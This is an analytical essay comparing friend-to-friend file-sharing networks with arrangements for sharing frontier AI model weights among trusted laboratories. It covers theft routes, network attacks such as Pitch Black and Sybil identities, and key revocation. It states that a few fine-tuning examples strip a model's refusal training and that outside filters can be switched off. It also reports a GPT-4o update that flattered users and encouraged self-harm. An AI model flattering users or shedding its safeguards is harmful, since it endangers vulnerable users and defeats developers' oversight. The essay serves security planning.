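# Friend-to-friend networks as a model for sharing AI model weights among trusted partners

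## Model weights, trusted partners and friend-to-friend networks

A friend-to-friend network is a computer network in which each user connects directly only to people they already know. New members join by invitation from an existing member, and in some designs nobody can expel a member. Programmers built many such networks in the 2000s, mostly so that people could share files and messages out of sight of strangers. The same structure can serve as a model for how an artificial intelligence developer might share the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, with trusted partners. Whether trust would be enough to support such sharing depends first on what the weights are.

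### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and the final numbers are stored in a very large file. To run the model, a computer turns the user's input into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result into text or images. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

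Anyone with the weights file, the software to run it and enough hardware can use the model on their own or rented machines without the developer finding out. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which is a further and much shorter round of training on examples they choose. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Researchers have tried to make downloadable models resist such tampering, but according to a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse their techniques. Filters that sit outside the model and screen its inputs and outputs are even easier to remove. A user who has the model can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

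A usable copy of the weights is one the holder can run, duplicate and pass on without anyone's permission. An account with the developer's chatbot is not a usable copy, and neither is an encrypted file if the holder lacks the key.

Most people use a model only through an account. They type into an application, or their software sends requests through an API (a connection that lets one program call on another), while the weights stay on machines that the developer or its host controls. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way, without receiving the weights. Hosting also lets the developer withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model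 whose weights OpenAI published for download. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but would have had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

Most writing on this contrast concerns weights that anyone may download, and it takes some care to see how much of it carries over to a private handover. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes from earlier work a list of five properties that set publicly downloadable weights apart:

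- more people have access;
- users can customise the model further;
- users can adapt and run it locally;
- the developer cannot withdraw access;
- the developer cannot monitor or moderate use.

Giving the weights to one vetted partner avoids the first of these for as long as the partner doesn't share the file. The other four still arise because the partner has a copy. A contract can require the partner to keep logs or to delete its copy on request. This helps, but the developer must either trust that the partner has complied or check.

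A developer might share a model's weights instead of only selling access because some partners need or want the weights themselves. A cloud company that serves the model to its own customers needs the weights on its servers. A government laboratory may want to run the model on a network with no connection to the internet. Outside evaluators can test a model more deeply when they can examine its internals, and Bengio and colleagues mention full access for auditors before release as one way to find faults early. Some customers, such as hospitals, do not want to send sensitive data to anyone else's servers and would rather run the model on their own.

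### Private networks and the older darknet

The network terms used here come largely from *Private Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Rogers and Bhatti, 2010), a survey of about two dozen systems. In a peer-to-peer network, the users' own computers supply the storage and connections, so no company's servers are needed. Rogers and Bhatti call such a network private if new users can join only by personal invitation, and they divide private networks by who may connect to whom. In a group-based network, any member of a group may connect directly to any other member, while users of a friend-to-friend network connect directly only to people they know. The software developer Dan Bricklin coined the term "friend-to-friend network" in 2000. WASTE, a small-group file-sharing program, is group-based, while Freenet, which stores files across its users' computers, can run as a friend-to-friend network.

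An older word for such networks is "darknet". *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft employees, used it for all the networks and technologies through which people share digital content, including friends swapping cassettes and floppy disks by hand. Here it means a private sharing network, though many readers will know the word from news stories about drug markets on the anonymity network Tor. Biddle, England and colleagues found it hard to judge whether lawsuits would permanently close the large public file-sharing services. If that happened, they thought sharing could retreat into small groups of friends, where outsiders could hardly observe it. They did not expect this to slow the spread of popular files much, because a student, for example, could pass files between a dormitory group, a family group and a group of old school friends.

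The paper's argument rests on three assumptions: some users will have a copyable version of any widely distributed item, users will copy items that interest them if they can, and fast connections link the users. The paper excludes military and industrial secrets because their owners do not distribute them to thousands or millions of near-anonymous customers. Model weights held by a dozen vetted laboratories seem much closer to industrial secrets than to commercially released music, so the paper's pessimistic forecast for copy protection does not directly apply to them.

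The structure of the argument does transfer to model weights. If every partner holds a usable copy, the first assumption is true by design, and large organisations have the fast connections that the third requires. The second assumption is about what people will choose to do. Choosing partners carefully is a bet that this assumption is false, and that members who could copy the file to outsiders will not. That may well be a good bet about the members' intentions, but it doesn't protect against an intruder, who can copy the file from a partner's machine whatever the partner intends.

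Darknets and groups that guard a frontier model also differ in purpose. The friends in a darknet wanted files to spread, and they hid from copyright owners and police so that they could keep copying. A group that guards a frontier model wants to stop the weights from spreading. It may have good reasons to admit people the way darknets did, but the builders of darknets never set out to keep files inside the network.

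### The arrangement in four rules

The arrangement to test is simple enough to state in full.

1. Existing members choose new members.
2. Each member holds a full, usable copy of the weights.
3. No central authority runs the network.
4. Nobody can remove a member.

Sharing on these terms is trust-only sharing, in which members receive full copies and only their good faith and care prevent a leak. The four rules are a thought experiment that takes features private networks have had in various combinations to the extreme. They omit the contracts, audits and special hardware of a real partnership to isolate what trust does by itself, so that we can then assess how much any added protection contributes.

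Under the third rule, the developer of the weights is only the first member of the network, even though it looks like a central authority. It picks the first partners, and after the handover it has no more control over their copies than they have over its own. The fourth rule is a separate restriction, because a network with no centre can still let its members expel one another, and some private networks have worked that way. How much this restriction matters depends on whether expelling a member would affect the copy that member already has.

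The rules don't specify whether the network is group-based or friend-to-friend. Twenty laboratories could follow the rules whether they all know and contact one another or each knows only the few it deals with.

### How a member becomes compromised

A member is compromised if its copy of the weights leaks. The definition ignores blame because the result is the same whether or not the member intended the leak. A copy can leak in three ways.

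The member may leak the weights. Because partners are organisations, the leak could be a decision by the leadership or the act of a single employee acting alone. Someone may also coerce or bribe the member, or one of its staff, into handing over the weights, or hack the member and steal them.

All three appear in the literature on protecting weights from theft. The research institute RAND published the best-known study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in 2024. It identifies 38 methods of attack and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells lists extortion, bribes and insider threats in one category, while other categories cover physical access to the machines and attacks through an organisation's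 suppliers. The study was written with developers in mind, but a partner with a full copy has the same file to protect and may have a much smaller security team.

Suppliers deserve more attention than discussions of trust usually give them, as a recent case shows. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It first reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it corrected this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes the models as incomplete model weights. By 9 November there had also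 been a second breach. Criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used the provider to reach those machines (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026).

The case is limited as evidence, because the incomplete models may not have been usable copies and nobody has reported that a frontier model was taken. Still, as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and within a year intruders had got at least as far as customers' unfinished models. None of the reports suggests bad faith at Fireworks. The company held other people's files, and an attacker got in once through stolen or misused credentials and once through a supplier. The company also took a month to establish that the first intrusion had touched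 models. A member of a trust-only network that has worked with a laboratory for ten years can probably judge whether the people there are honest. It is far less able to judge the laboratory's cloud provider, which it may never have heard of.

### Exposing the members and exposing the file

Compromising one member can expose both the identities of other members and the weights themselves. Private networks were a response to the first danger, and the friend-to-friend design helps with it. In a network of 20 laboratories where each connects to three others, an attacker who takes over one laboratory's computers learns of three more. In a group-based network of the same size, where any member can connect to any other, the attacker may learn of all 19 others. Rogers and Bhatti likewise write that every newcomer to a group-based network reduces the existing members' privacy, while a friend-to-friend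 network can in principle keep growing without that loss.

In both the friend-to-friend network and the group-based network, the attacker gets one complete copy of the model. The 19 copies still out of reach make no difference, since they are all the same file. Limiting how many members an attacker can find therefore does not limit how much of the model the attacker gets.

A developer could also do the reverse by publishing the names of all its partners and giving them access through an API, while keeping the weights on its own machines. This would make the membership fully public without giving any partner a usable copy of the weights.

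Members can also do much more about exposed identities than about leaked weights. Those whose identities have come out can change their network addresses and encryption keys, cut the link to the compromised laboratory and watch for further attacks. These steps may not undo the harm, but they can contain it. If the weights leak, websites can take down copies they find, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can get the file from someone who stored it or posted it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a stolen closed model could be worse than a model its developer chose to publish. Closed models are on average more capable, and a developer that plans a public release can prepare for it, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A developer that never meant to release the weights may have made no such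 preparations.

Secrecy among the members can make a leak harder to deal with. In a friend-to-friend network where each laboratory knows only its own contacts, no one has a full list of who holds a copy of the weights, so no one can warn all the holders or check whose copy leaked.

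## How members join a trust-only network and what each one can see

WASTE is an example of a network that admits people on trust alone. Nullsoft, the company behind the Winamp music player, released it in May 2003. Winamp's creator, Justin Frankel, also created WASTE, according to BetaNews' *Nullsoft Encrypts Communication with WASTE* (2003). An introductory note, Nullsoft's *WASTE* (2003), recommends the program for trusted groups of about 10 to 50 nodes (computers running the program), such as small companies and teams. The original design document, *WASTE* (2003), gives two reasons for keeping groups small: traffic grows faster than membership because many messages go to everyone, and each member needs to trust all the others.

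WASTE does not suit files as large as model weights. Its manual, *WASTE Official Documentation & FAQ* (LANman, sH4RD and castleofmusic, 2004), recommends it for files much smaller than the contents of a CD. A group of laboratories would have to move the weights some other way but could still admit members as WASTE does.

### Joining WASTE

Suppose Ana wants to join a WASTE network to which her friend Ben already belongs.

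1. Ana's program creates a pair of keys. She can give the public key to anyone, but the private key stays on her computer. She and Ben swap public keys, ideally in person, and each adds the other's key to a list of accepted keys.
2. Ana enters the network address of Ben's computer, or of any other member who has accepted her key and can receive connections.
3. The two computers check each other. Each sends a short code derived from its public key, and the other breaks off if it doesn't recognise the code. Each then encrypts a random test value with the other's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The same exchange sets up the encryption for the link.
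4. Ben's program passes Ana's public key on to the other members and passes their keys to her. Their computers can then connect to hers directly.

Only Ana and Ben have to make a decision. Nullsoft's *WASTE Security Model and Implementation* describes swapping keys by hand as necessary for the first connection, after which the program by default exchanges keys with the other members automatically. Ben's vouching for Ana is therefore enough for the whole group, including members who have never heard of her.

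LANman and colleagues advised users to switch off the automatic sharing and acceptance of keys, because trust could otherwise spread to people whom some members did not trust. Switching it off gives only limited protection. If Carla refuses Ana's key but accepts Ben's, Ana can't connect to Carla directly, but Ben's computer will relay messages and files between them.

These settings help explain why descriptions of WASTE disagree. People often call it friend-to-friend, and a user who approves every key by hand does connect directly only to people they chose. Rogers and Bhatti class it as group-based, which fits a network with automatic key exchange. Their label better reflects what a compromised member can learn, because even a careful user is visible to the whole group.

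If a member of one WASTE network connects to a member of another, the two networks merge, even if nobody decided to admit the new people. LANman and colleagues warn that users may not trust everyone in the other network. Groups can prevent accidental mergers by setting different network names, which work as shared passwords. Two groups of laboratories could merge in the same way if one laboratory belonged to both and the rules let it introduce their members to each other.

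The key check shows that the computer at the other end has the right private key, but not who is using that computer. According to the manual, someone who obtains a user's key files can impersonate that user if the user chose to store the password. Other members would still see that user's name and a valid key.

### What a WASTE member can see

Once Ana connects, her screen lists everyone online. The WASTE design document explains that each program regularly announces its user's presence to the whole network and can request everyone else's names. She can also search and browse the files others have chosen to share.

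The manual contradicts itself about who can see a user's network address. According to one answer, only people whose keys the user has approved can see it, but according to another, the program broadcasts it to everyone connected. The difference matters little when automatic acceptance is on, because each user's program then approves everybody's keys.

A member can also see a lot of traffic meant for others. WASTE encrypts each link between two computers but has no end-to-end encryption, so a computer that relays a message decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next link. Its owner can therefore read the message or forge one in another member's name. Nullsoft told users that "your friends can spy on you" and added that they were presumably not worried about their friends. Chat messages and file requests go to the whole network, so any member can read them.

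Forgery may be the bigger danger for a group of laboratories. An attacker who controlled one member's computer could send the others a message that seemed to come from the developer, perhaps asking them to install a new program for running the model, and so compromise their computers too. End-to-end encryption with signed messages would stop this attack, and a modern design would surely include both. These measures would not hide the list of members, because WASTE announces that list on purpose.

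### Turtle and Freenet

Turtle, a design from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, is much stricter about who may connect to whom. Popescu, Crispo and Tanenbaum, in *Safe and Private Data Sharing with Turtle*, modelled it on how people under repressive governments pass banned books and recordings to close friends. A user connects only to friends, and a friend's friends do not automatically become the user's own. Two friends can set up an encrypted link using questions whose answers they both know from shared experience, so they need no central authority to vouch for them.

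To find a file, a user's computer sends a request to all the user's friends, with a number that limits how many steps the request may travel. Each computer that receives the request checks its own files, lowers the number by one and forwards the request to its owner's other friends. Answers return along the same route. At every step, the relaying computer replaces the previous address with its own, so the user learns only which friend delivered the answer. If the user wants the file, it comes back along the shortest of these routes.

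A compromised Turtle member therefore knows its friends and sees the requests and answers that pass through its computer. It can sometimes tell that an answer came from a friend's own computer, because each answer carries a count of the steps it has travelled. Popescu and colleagues note that removing these counts would completely hide both the requester and the responder. They use the term "confined damage" to mean that a break-in at one computer affects only that computer and its friends.

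Relaying would be a serious drawback for sharing model weights. The Turtle paper describes encryption on each link but none from end to end, so every computer along the route could read and keep the file it forwards. That would reveal nothing new to laboratories that already had the weights, but an organisation admitted for another purpose, such as discussing safety tests, could get a copy just by being on the route.

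Turtle's requests spread in all directions, which creates heavy traffic in a large network. Freenet 0.7 sends each request along one path at a time, even though no computer has a map of the network. Clarke, Sandberg and colleagues describe how this works in *Private Communication Through a Network of Trusted Connections*. New users exchange certificates with people they already trust, and each computer responds only to computers whose certificates its owner has imported. Every computer also has a position on a circle, a number between 0 and 1 that it first picks at random, and each file's key corresponds to a point on the same circle. A computer forwards a request to the neighbour closest to that point. If the path leads nowhere, the request backs up and takes another.

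This would work badly if positions stayed random, because a neighbour with a position near the file might be no closer to it in the actual network. The computers therefore swap positions from time to time but keep the same connections. Before a possible swap, two computers calculate the distance on the circle from each of them to each of its neighbours and multiply all these distances together. They then calculate what the product would be after the swap. They swap if the product would not increase. Otherwise, they swap with a probability equal to the old product divided by the new one, so a swap that would double the product goes ahead half the time. Occasionally accepting swaps that increase the product stops the network from settling too early into a poor arrangement. Over time, computers that are close in the network end up close on the circle, and requests can travel between strangers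 who never connect directly.

A compromised Freenet member knows its neighbours and can see what they request. Clarke and colleagues accept this because neighbours are trusted friends. The member may also learn the positions of its neighbours' neighbours, which are numbers on a circle and don't reveal who the people are. Freenet stores files as small encrypted blocks, so a computer that holds a block can't read it without the file's address, which contains or leads to the decryption key. Someone who has the address can fetch the blocks and rebuild the file.

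The project, now called Hyphanet, later fixed a flaw that let a directly connected computer work out whether its neighbour was uploading a file or just forwarding it. According to the release notes, the attack does not work in pure friend-to-friend mode when a user's friends are trustworthy, but that condition fails if one of those friends is compromised.

Freenet also has an open mode, in which computers connect to strangers and members are much easier to find. In *Membership-Concealing Overlay Networks*, Vasserman, Jansen and colleagues (2009) placed 80 marked computers in the open network to see how fast an attacker could find the members. One attacker that announced itself at random points found all 80 in two and a half hours. Over the whole experiment, the researchers collected about 11,100 distinct identities. The friend-to-friend mode is designed to prevent this kind of harvesting.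 RetroShare, a chat and file-sharing program, takes a middle course by letting users talk through mutual friends before they ask for a direct connection.

### Six laboratories and one compromised member

A small example shows how much a network's design affects what leaks. Six laboratories, A to F, each hold a full copy of the same model's weights. In the friend-to-friend version, they have six links: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and B–E. In the group-based version, any laboratory can see and contact any other. In each version, an attacker takes over one laboratory's computers.

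| Compromised laboratory | Others exposed, friend-to-friend | Others exposed, group-based | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or F | 1 | 5 | Escape |
| C or D | 2 | 5 | Escape |
| B or E | 3 | 5 | Escape |

If the attacker takes over B, the friend-to-friend design exposes A, C and E, while the group-based design exposes all five others. On average, the friend-to-friend design exposes two laboratories instead of five. The attacker gets the weights in every case, since any one copy is enough.

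The protection for members also weakens if the attacker keeps going. From B, the attacker can try to break into A, C and E, and breaking into E would reveal D and F. Clarke and colleagues say an attacker would have to work through a friend-to-friend network this way, taking over one computer and then moving on to its neighbours. This takes longer than reading a list of members, and each further break-in is another chance for someone to notice. An attacker who only wants the weights has no reason to take that risk.

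A few well-connected members can reveal most of a network, so Vasserman and colleagues call an attack on them the "celebrity attack". A network for sharing weights would probably start with one such member, the developer, which picks the first partners and therefore knows all of them. An intruder at the developer could find the whole first round of members at once. Limiting how many partners each laboratory deals with would help only if someone other than the developer recruited most of the partners.

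Hiding members from one another can also conflict with making the network work well, because Freenet's routing needs plenty of links. Clarke and colleagues tested its friend-to-friend mode on a simulated network in which every user had at least 20 trusted contacts. If twenty laboratories tried to match that, each would link to all 19 others, and the network would be no different from a group-based one. Laboratories also know one another from conferences, joint papers and press releases, so the software could hide the links between them without hiding who is likely to be a member.

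### The attack on Freenet's routing

Restricting what members can see also makes it harder for them to check what others tell them. *Routing in the Dark* (Evans, GauthierDickey and Grothoff, 2007) demonstrated this with an attack on Freenet's position swapping.

The attacker joins as an ordinary member and chooses a position, say 0.5. It then offers to swap positions with a neighbour, inventing other neighbours whose positions make the swap look worthwhile. The real neighbour moves to 0.5, and the attacker discards the position it received, claims 0.5 again or a number very close to it, and repeats the process. Each round removes one of the random positions the network relies on. Unmodified computers then spread the attacker's positions further through normal swaps.

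Evans and colleagues tested this on 800 nodes running the actual Freenet 0.7 code, spread over up to 18 machines. They filled a quarter of the network's storage with files and let it run normally for 75 rounds of 90 seconds. Then two, four or eight nodes (0.25% to 1% of the total) began to attack. Most nodes became crowded around eight points on the circle. The few that remained elsewhere became responsible for far more files than they could store and discarded the excess. By round 200, about three hours into the attack, the network had lost between 15% and 60% of its content on average, depending on the number of attackers.

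The test probably overstates how much a real network would have lost. Freenet normally keeps extra copies of files on computers along the way, but the researchers switched this off to study the routing alone. They also found that damage can occur without an attacker, because when many people join briefly and then leave for good, their departures can gradually push the remaining positions together. Freenet's users had already noticed this clustering but didn't know the cause.

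The researchers considered several defences, such as having members prove that their claimed neighbours exist, but found none satisfactory. A node can communicate only with its direct neighbours, so an attacker can fake evidence about anyone further away. Letting nodes contact their neighbours' neighbours would solve that problem, but it would sacrifice some of the concealment that the friend-to-friend design is meant to provide.

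Freenet had no workable fix for the Pitch Black attack until 2021. ArneBab's *Mitigate the Pitch Black attack (the simulation works)* attributes the original version to Oskar Sandberg, who had helped design the routing. In a message to the Freenet developers' list, Arne Babenhauserheide wrote that the project had known of a fix since 2008 but had not adopted it because nobody had simulated it. A simulation in 2016 was encouraging, but he and a colleague later found a weakness in the original plan and revised it. In the revised plan, each computer regularly stores some random data and later tries to retrieve it. If the data has vanished, the computer moves to the position where the data should have been, which refills the empty part of the circle. Babenhauserheide thought attackers could still slow the network down but could no longer disable it. Stefanie Roos, who reviewed the plan on the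 Freenet list, agreed that it seemed to stop the existing attack but worried about modified versions. Freenet (2021) announced the finished fix, along with a test in which the network recovered from the attack.

A similar attack would do little direct harm to laboratories that already have the weights, since it makes files hard to find and each laboratory has its own copy. It is still relevant because the attacker relied on lies that other members could not check. Suppose laboratory B tells A that C and E both keep their copies on well-protected machines. In a strict friend-to-friend network, A has no connection to C or E, so it cannot verify this. If B is compromised, A may keep believing the assurance for as long as that suits the attacker.

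### Fake identities and approval by several members

An attacker can also invent members. In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation runs many identities that look independent. Group-based networks are especially exposed because a member who can invite people can also invite fake identities. Rogers and Bhatti describe an attacker who automatically invites new identities faster than other users can remove them by hand. An attacker can also abandon an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new name.

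Both friend-to-friend papers claim strong protection against attacks that use fake identities. Popescu and colleagues call Turtle immune unless the attacker gets its fakes accepted as friends, and Clarke and colleagues argue that the number of real people an attacker can fool matters most. Rogers and Bhatti are more cautious. They agree that users can tell their own friends apart, so each identity close to a user belongs to a different person, but they do not think friend-to-friend links prevent every identity attack. The attack by Evans and colleagues supports this caution, because it needed only a handful of real members and the neighbours they invented existed only in false messages.

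A more direct defence is to require several existing members to approve each invitation. Suppose a network of 20 laboratories admits a newcomer only if a quarter of the members agree, which means five approvals. A compromised laboratory can approve a fake laboratory it has invented, but at first it must persuade four others to do the same. Each fake member gives it another vote, but the number of approvals needed also rises as the group grows. It would have to get six fake laboratories past the others before it had enough votes to admit more by itself. If one approval were enough, it could admit all six without anyone else's agreement.

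This works as long as the members know the candidates. In a network of 400, the same rule would require 100 approvals, and few real newcomers would be known to that many members. The members would then have to turn away good candidates or approve people on someone else's recommendation. If they all rely on the same recommendation, the hundred approvals give little more assurance than one. Rogers and Bhatti say this is why the method does not scale to large groups.

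Vasserman and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a fixed number of approvals. One of their designs limits how many direct neighbours a member may have, and a newcomer needs invitations from at least half that number. With a limit of ten, at least five acquaintances must invite the newcomer, whether the network has 50 members or 5,000. The limit also protects against celebrity attacks. But the design relies on a central authority to manage invitations and count neighbours, which the third rule of trust-only sharing excludes. The researchers hoped later versions could spread this work among members.

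For a dozen or so laboratories, approval by several members is practical and seems clearly better than letting one member decide. It reduces secrecy, since everyone who votes has to know who is applying. Members can only judge whether a candidate is genuine and seems trustworthy when it applies, so their approval can't protect the network if that laboratory is hacked later.

The number of fake identities matters less when a network shares weights than when it shares ordinary files. An attacker who controls one member already has the current model, though more fake members might bring extra votes or receive later models. An outside attacker needs to succeed only once, because a front company that passes as a research laboratory receives the full weights when it joins. A defence that only limits the number of fake members is useful in Freenet, which can keep working with a few among thousands,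 but it is not enough for a network that gives every member the weights.

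## Why members cannot be removed, and what removal could achieve

When the members of a trust-only network learn that a laboratory among them has suffered a break-in, they will probably want to remove it from the network. Removing a member was almost impossible in WASTE but routine in Groove, a 2000s program for shared office work. Neither program could take back files that a removed member had already saved elsewhere.

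### Why WASTE could not expel anyone

Suppose 19 members of a 20-member WASTE network agree to remove the other member, Ana. She can connect because their programs hold her public key, and the network has no central member list, so everyone she could connect to has to delete her key. Nullsoft admitted that this made removing a key "very difficult" and suggested that a future version might fix the problem.

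If 18 members delete Ana's key but Dan is travelling and has left his computer running, Ana's program can connect to his. Through Dan's computer, she can again read the chat, search for files and send messages to everyone. If automatic key exchange is on, Dan's program may even send her key back to members who have deleted it. The 18 could cut Dan off too, but they would lose a member they wanted to keep.

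They could also change the network name that members need to connect. Everyone would have to switch at about the same time, and someone would have to tell them the new name outside the group chat, which Ana can read. The surest remedy is to start a new network and move everyone except Ana into it. Even then, any one member could let her back in by giving her the new name and accepting her key.

Evicting a member from a friend-to-friend network is awkward because everyone linked to it must cut their links, which can also disconnect others. In the earlier example of six laboratories, B has links to A, C and E. If C refuses to cut its link, B stays connected to the whole network through C. If all three cut their links, A loses its only link and drops out too. A may not know any other member it could ask for a new connection.

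### The case for having no power to expel

Rogers and Bhatti argue that WASTE users have a reason to be careful about whom they invite, because a group can hardly remove a member who misbehaves. This caution also helps to keep groups small. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the program's design, not on measurements of how users behaved. Laboratories that share weights would benefit from such caution, since each invitation hands over the whole model. However, a cautious group might also turn away an outside evaluator who could have found a dangerous fault.

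A second argument is that if nobody can expel anyone, an attacker who controls one member can't take over the network by expelling the others. If any laboratory could expel any other, an intruder at B could expel the developer or whichever laboratory first noticed something wrong. If B and C accused each other, the one that acted first would win, and the remaining members might not know which to believe.

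Requiring a vote reduces this danger but slows justified evictions. If evicting one of 20 laboratories takes 11 votes, an attacker would need to control or deceive 11 laboratories to force someone out. The same rule lets a compromised laboratory stay until 11 others are convinced of the compromise, which could take weeks if the evidence is unclear.

The takeover argument is strongest for groups that mainly need to keep talking, such as dissidents under a hostile government. Laboratories that already have the weights have less to lose. A wrongly evicted laboratory misses later versions and warnings, but it keeps its copy of the model, and its staff can still phone colleagues at other laboratories to object. For these laboratories, the risk of takeover seems a good reason to limit who can evict members, but a weak reason to ban eviction altogether.

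### How Groove evicted members

Groove let a team share a workspace, a collection of documents and messages that every member's computer stored in full. When someone changed a document, the program encrypted the change and sent it to the others. All members shared a secret key, the group key, which let them read these changes. WASTE has no such key, which is why Rogers and Bhatti say its groups find eviction hard.

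To evict someone from a Groove workspace, a member's program created a new group key and sent it to the remaining members, a process known as rekeying. Rogers and Bhatti write that any member could evict any other, but Microsoft (2007), in a paper on the security of Office Groove 2007, writes that only a workspace's managers could do so by default. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings.

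Groove encrypted the new key separately for each remaining member, using a key shared only by that member and the sender. The evicted person received a notice of the eviction but not the new key, so they could not read later updates. If Dan was travelling, his program could collect the new key automatically when it next went online. Groove needed only one authorised decision to evict someone, whereas a WASTE group has to persuade every member to act.

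### Rekeying with a tree of keys

Groove's method requires one encrypted message for each remaining member. This is manageable in a team of eight but slow in a very large group whose members come and go. *Key Management for Multicast* (1999), by Wallner, Harder and Agee of the US National Security Agency, recommends arranging the keys in a tree for such groups. Its examples include military simulations with a thousand or more participants, in which an organiser might need to drop someone within a second.

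In an example group of eight members, numbered 1 to 8, each member has a personal key that it shares only with a central server. The server also creates a key for each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), a key for each half of the group (1–4 and 5–8) and one group key for all eight. Every member therefore holds four keys. Member 8, for example, holds its personal key, the key for 7–8, the key for 5–8 and the group key.

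If the group evicts member 8, the server must replace the three shared keys that member 8 knows, starting at the bottom of the tree.

1. It sends the new 7–8 key to member 7, encrypted with member 7's personal key.
2. It sends the new 5–8 key to member 7, encrypted with the new 7–8 key.
3. It sends the new 5–8 key to members 5 and 6, encrypted with their pair key.
4. It sends the new group key to members 5, 6 and 7, encrypted with the new 5–8 key.
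5. It sends the new group key to members 1 to 4, encrypted with the key for their half.

Member 8 can intercept all five messages but cannot read any of them, because it has none of the keys that protect them. The tree saves work because members 1 to 4 already share a key that member 8 never had, so they need only one message between them.

In general, a group of n members needs log₂(n) levels of shared keys, where log₂(n) is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. The lowest level takes one message because the evicted member had only one partner there. Every other level takes two, one for each branch below it. The total is 2·log₂(n) − 1 messages, which is 5 for eight members and 19 for 1,024. The server can send fewer messages by putting several keys into one longer message.

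| Members before eviction | A separate message to each remaining member | Tree, one key per message | Tree, several keys per message | Keys each member holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| 131,072 | 131,071 | 33 | 17 | 18 |

Wallner and colleagues also considered a scheme that evicts a member with a single unencrypted message. Each member holds a secret number for every other member but not the one for itself. When someone announces that member 20 is evicted, everyone else calculates a new group key from the old key and member 20's number. Member 20 can't calculate the new key because it is the only one without that number. But if the group evicts two members, they can give each other the missing numbers and work out the new key. The tree resists this, because evicted members who pool their keys can read only what one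 of them could already have read alone.

A network of 20 laboratories would gain little from a tree, because 19 short messages are easy to send. A harder problem for the network is that the basic tree needs a server to create all the shared keys and decide when to replace them. Trust-only sharing has no central authority, so someone else would have to do this work.

### Messaging Layer Security

*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023), a standard for encrypted group messaging, lets members do most of this work themselves in groups of two to several thousand. The protocol uses a tree in which each point has a public key that everyone can see and a private key that only the members below that point may know. Any member can therefore encrypt a message for any branch of the tree, and nobody needs to hold all the private keys.

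The protocol divides a group's history into periods called epochs, each with its own secret. To evict a member, another member proposes the removal and then sends a message called a commit, which starts a new epoch. The commit gives everyone except the evicted member fresh random data, which their programs use to calculate the new epoch's secret. In a full tree of n members, this takes about log₂(n) encryptions instead of n − 1.

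The standard does not specify who may remove whom. Any member can technically send the messages needed to remove another, but a group can add rules that restrict removal to certain members. Barnes and colleagues explain that the service delivering the group's messages could enforce such a rule.

Members also replace their own keys regularly, typically every few hours or days. This can help a trustworthy laboratory that was hacked. If the intruder copied its messaging keys but no longer has access to its computers, the next replacement locks the intruder out of later messages without the group having to evict anyone. An intruder who still has access can copy the new keys.

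Messaging Layer Security does not fully satisfy the rule against a central authority. It relies on a trusted service to confirm that each key belongs to its claimed owner, and an attacker who controlled that service could impersonate members. Twenty laboratories might do these checks themselves by comparing keys in person. A malicious member can also send a faulty commit that some members accept and others can't process. Those locked out then have to rejoin, or the group has to start again. This supports part of the takeover argument, since a bad member can disrupt the group through the same mechanism used to remove bad members.

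### A partner evicted between two versions

Wallner and colleagues wanted rekeying to stop people who had left a group from reading "any subsequent traffic". It does not protect anything sent earlier, and for shared weights this limit matters more than any detail of the tree.

Suppose a developer sends version 1 of a model to eight partners in January. In March an intruder breaks into partner 8 and copies the weights. In April the other partners learn of the break-in and evict partner 8, using the five messages described above. In June the developer encrypts version 2 with the new group key and sends it out.

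| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners 1 to 7 | Hold a usable copy | Hold a usable copy |
| Partner 8, evicted in April | Still holds a usable copy | Cannot decrypt it |
| The intruder at partner 8 | Holds a usable copy | Cannot decrypt it |

The eviction kept partner 8 from receiving version 2 in June, when an intruder who was still inside could have copied that as well. But it did not protect version 1. Partner 8 could read that file in January, and a new group key in April doesn't change a file already on its disks. Even if partner 8 had kept only the encrypted download, it would still have the old key that opens it.

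How much an eviction protects depends on when it happens. If the developer had released version 2 in late March, after the break-in but before anyone noticed, the intruder could have taken both versions, and the eviction in April would have protected neither. Fireworks AI needed a month, and a group that releases a new version every few months could easily send one out during a delay that long.

The new key also works only if all seven remaining partners keep version 2 to themselves. Any of them could decrypt it and give it to partner 8, perhaps because its staff think the eviction was unfair. If version 2 is only a light revision, partner 8 may nearly match it by fine-tuning version 1. Eviction protects later models best when they are much better than the ones the evicted partner already has.

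### Asking for the copy back

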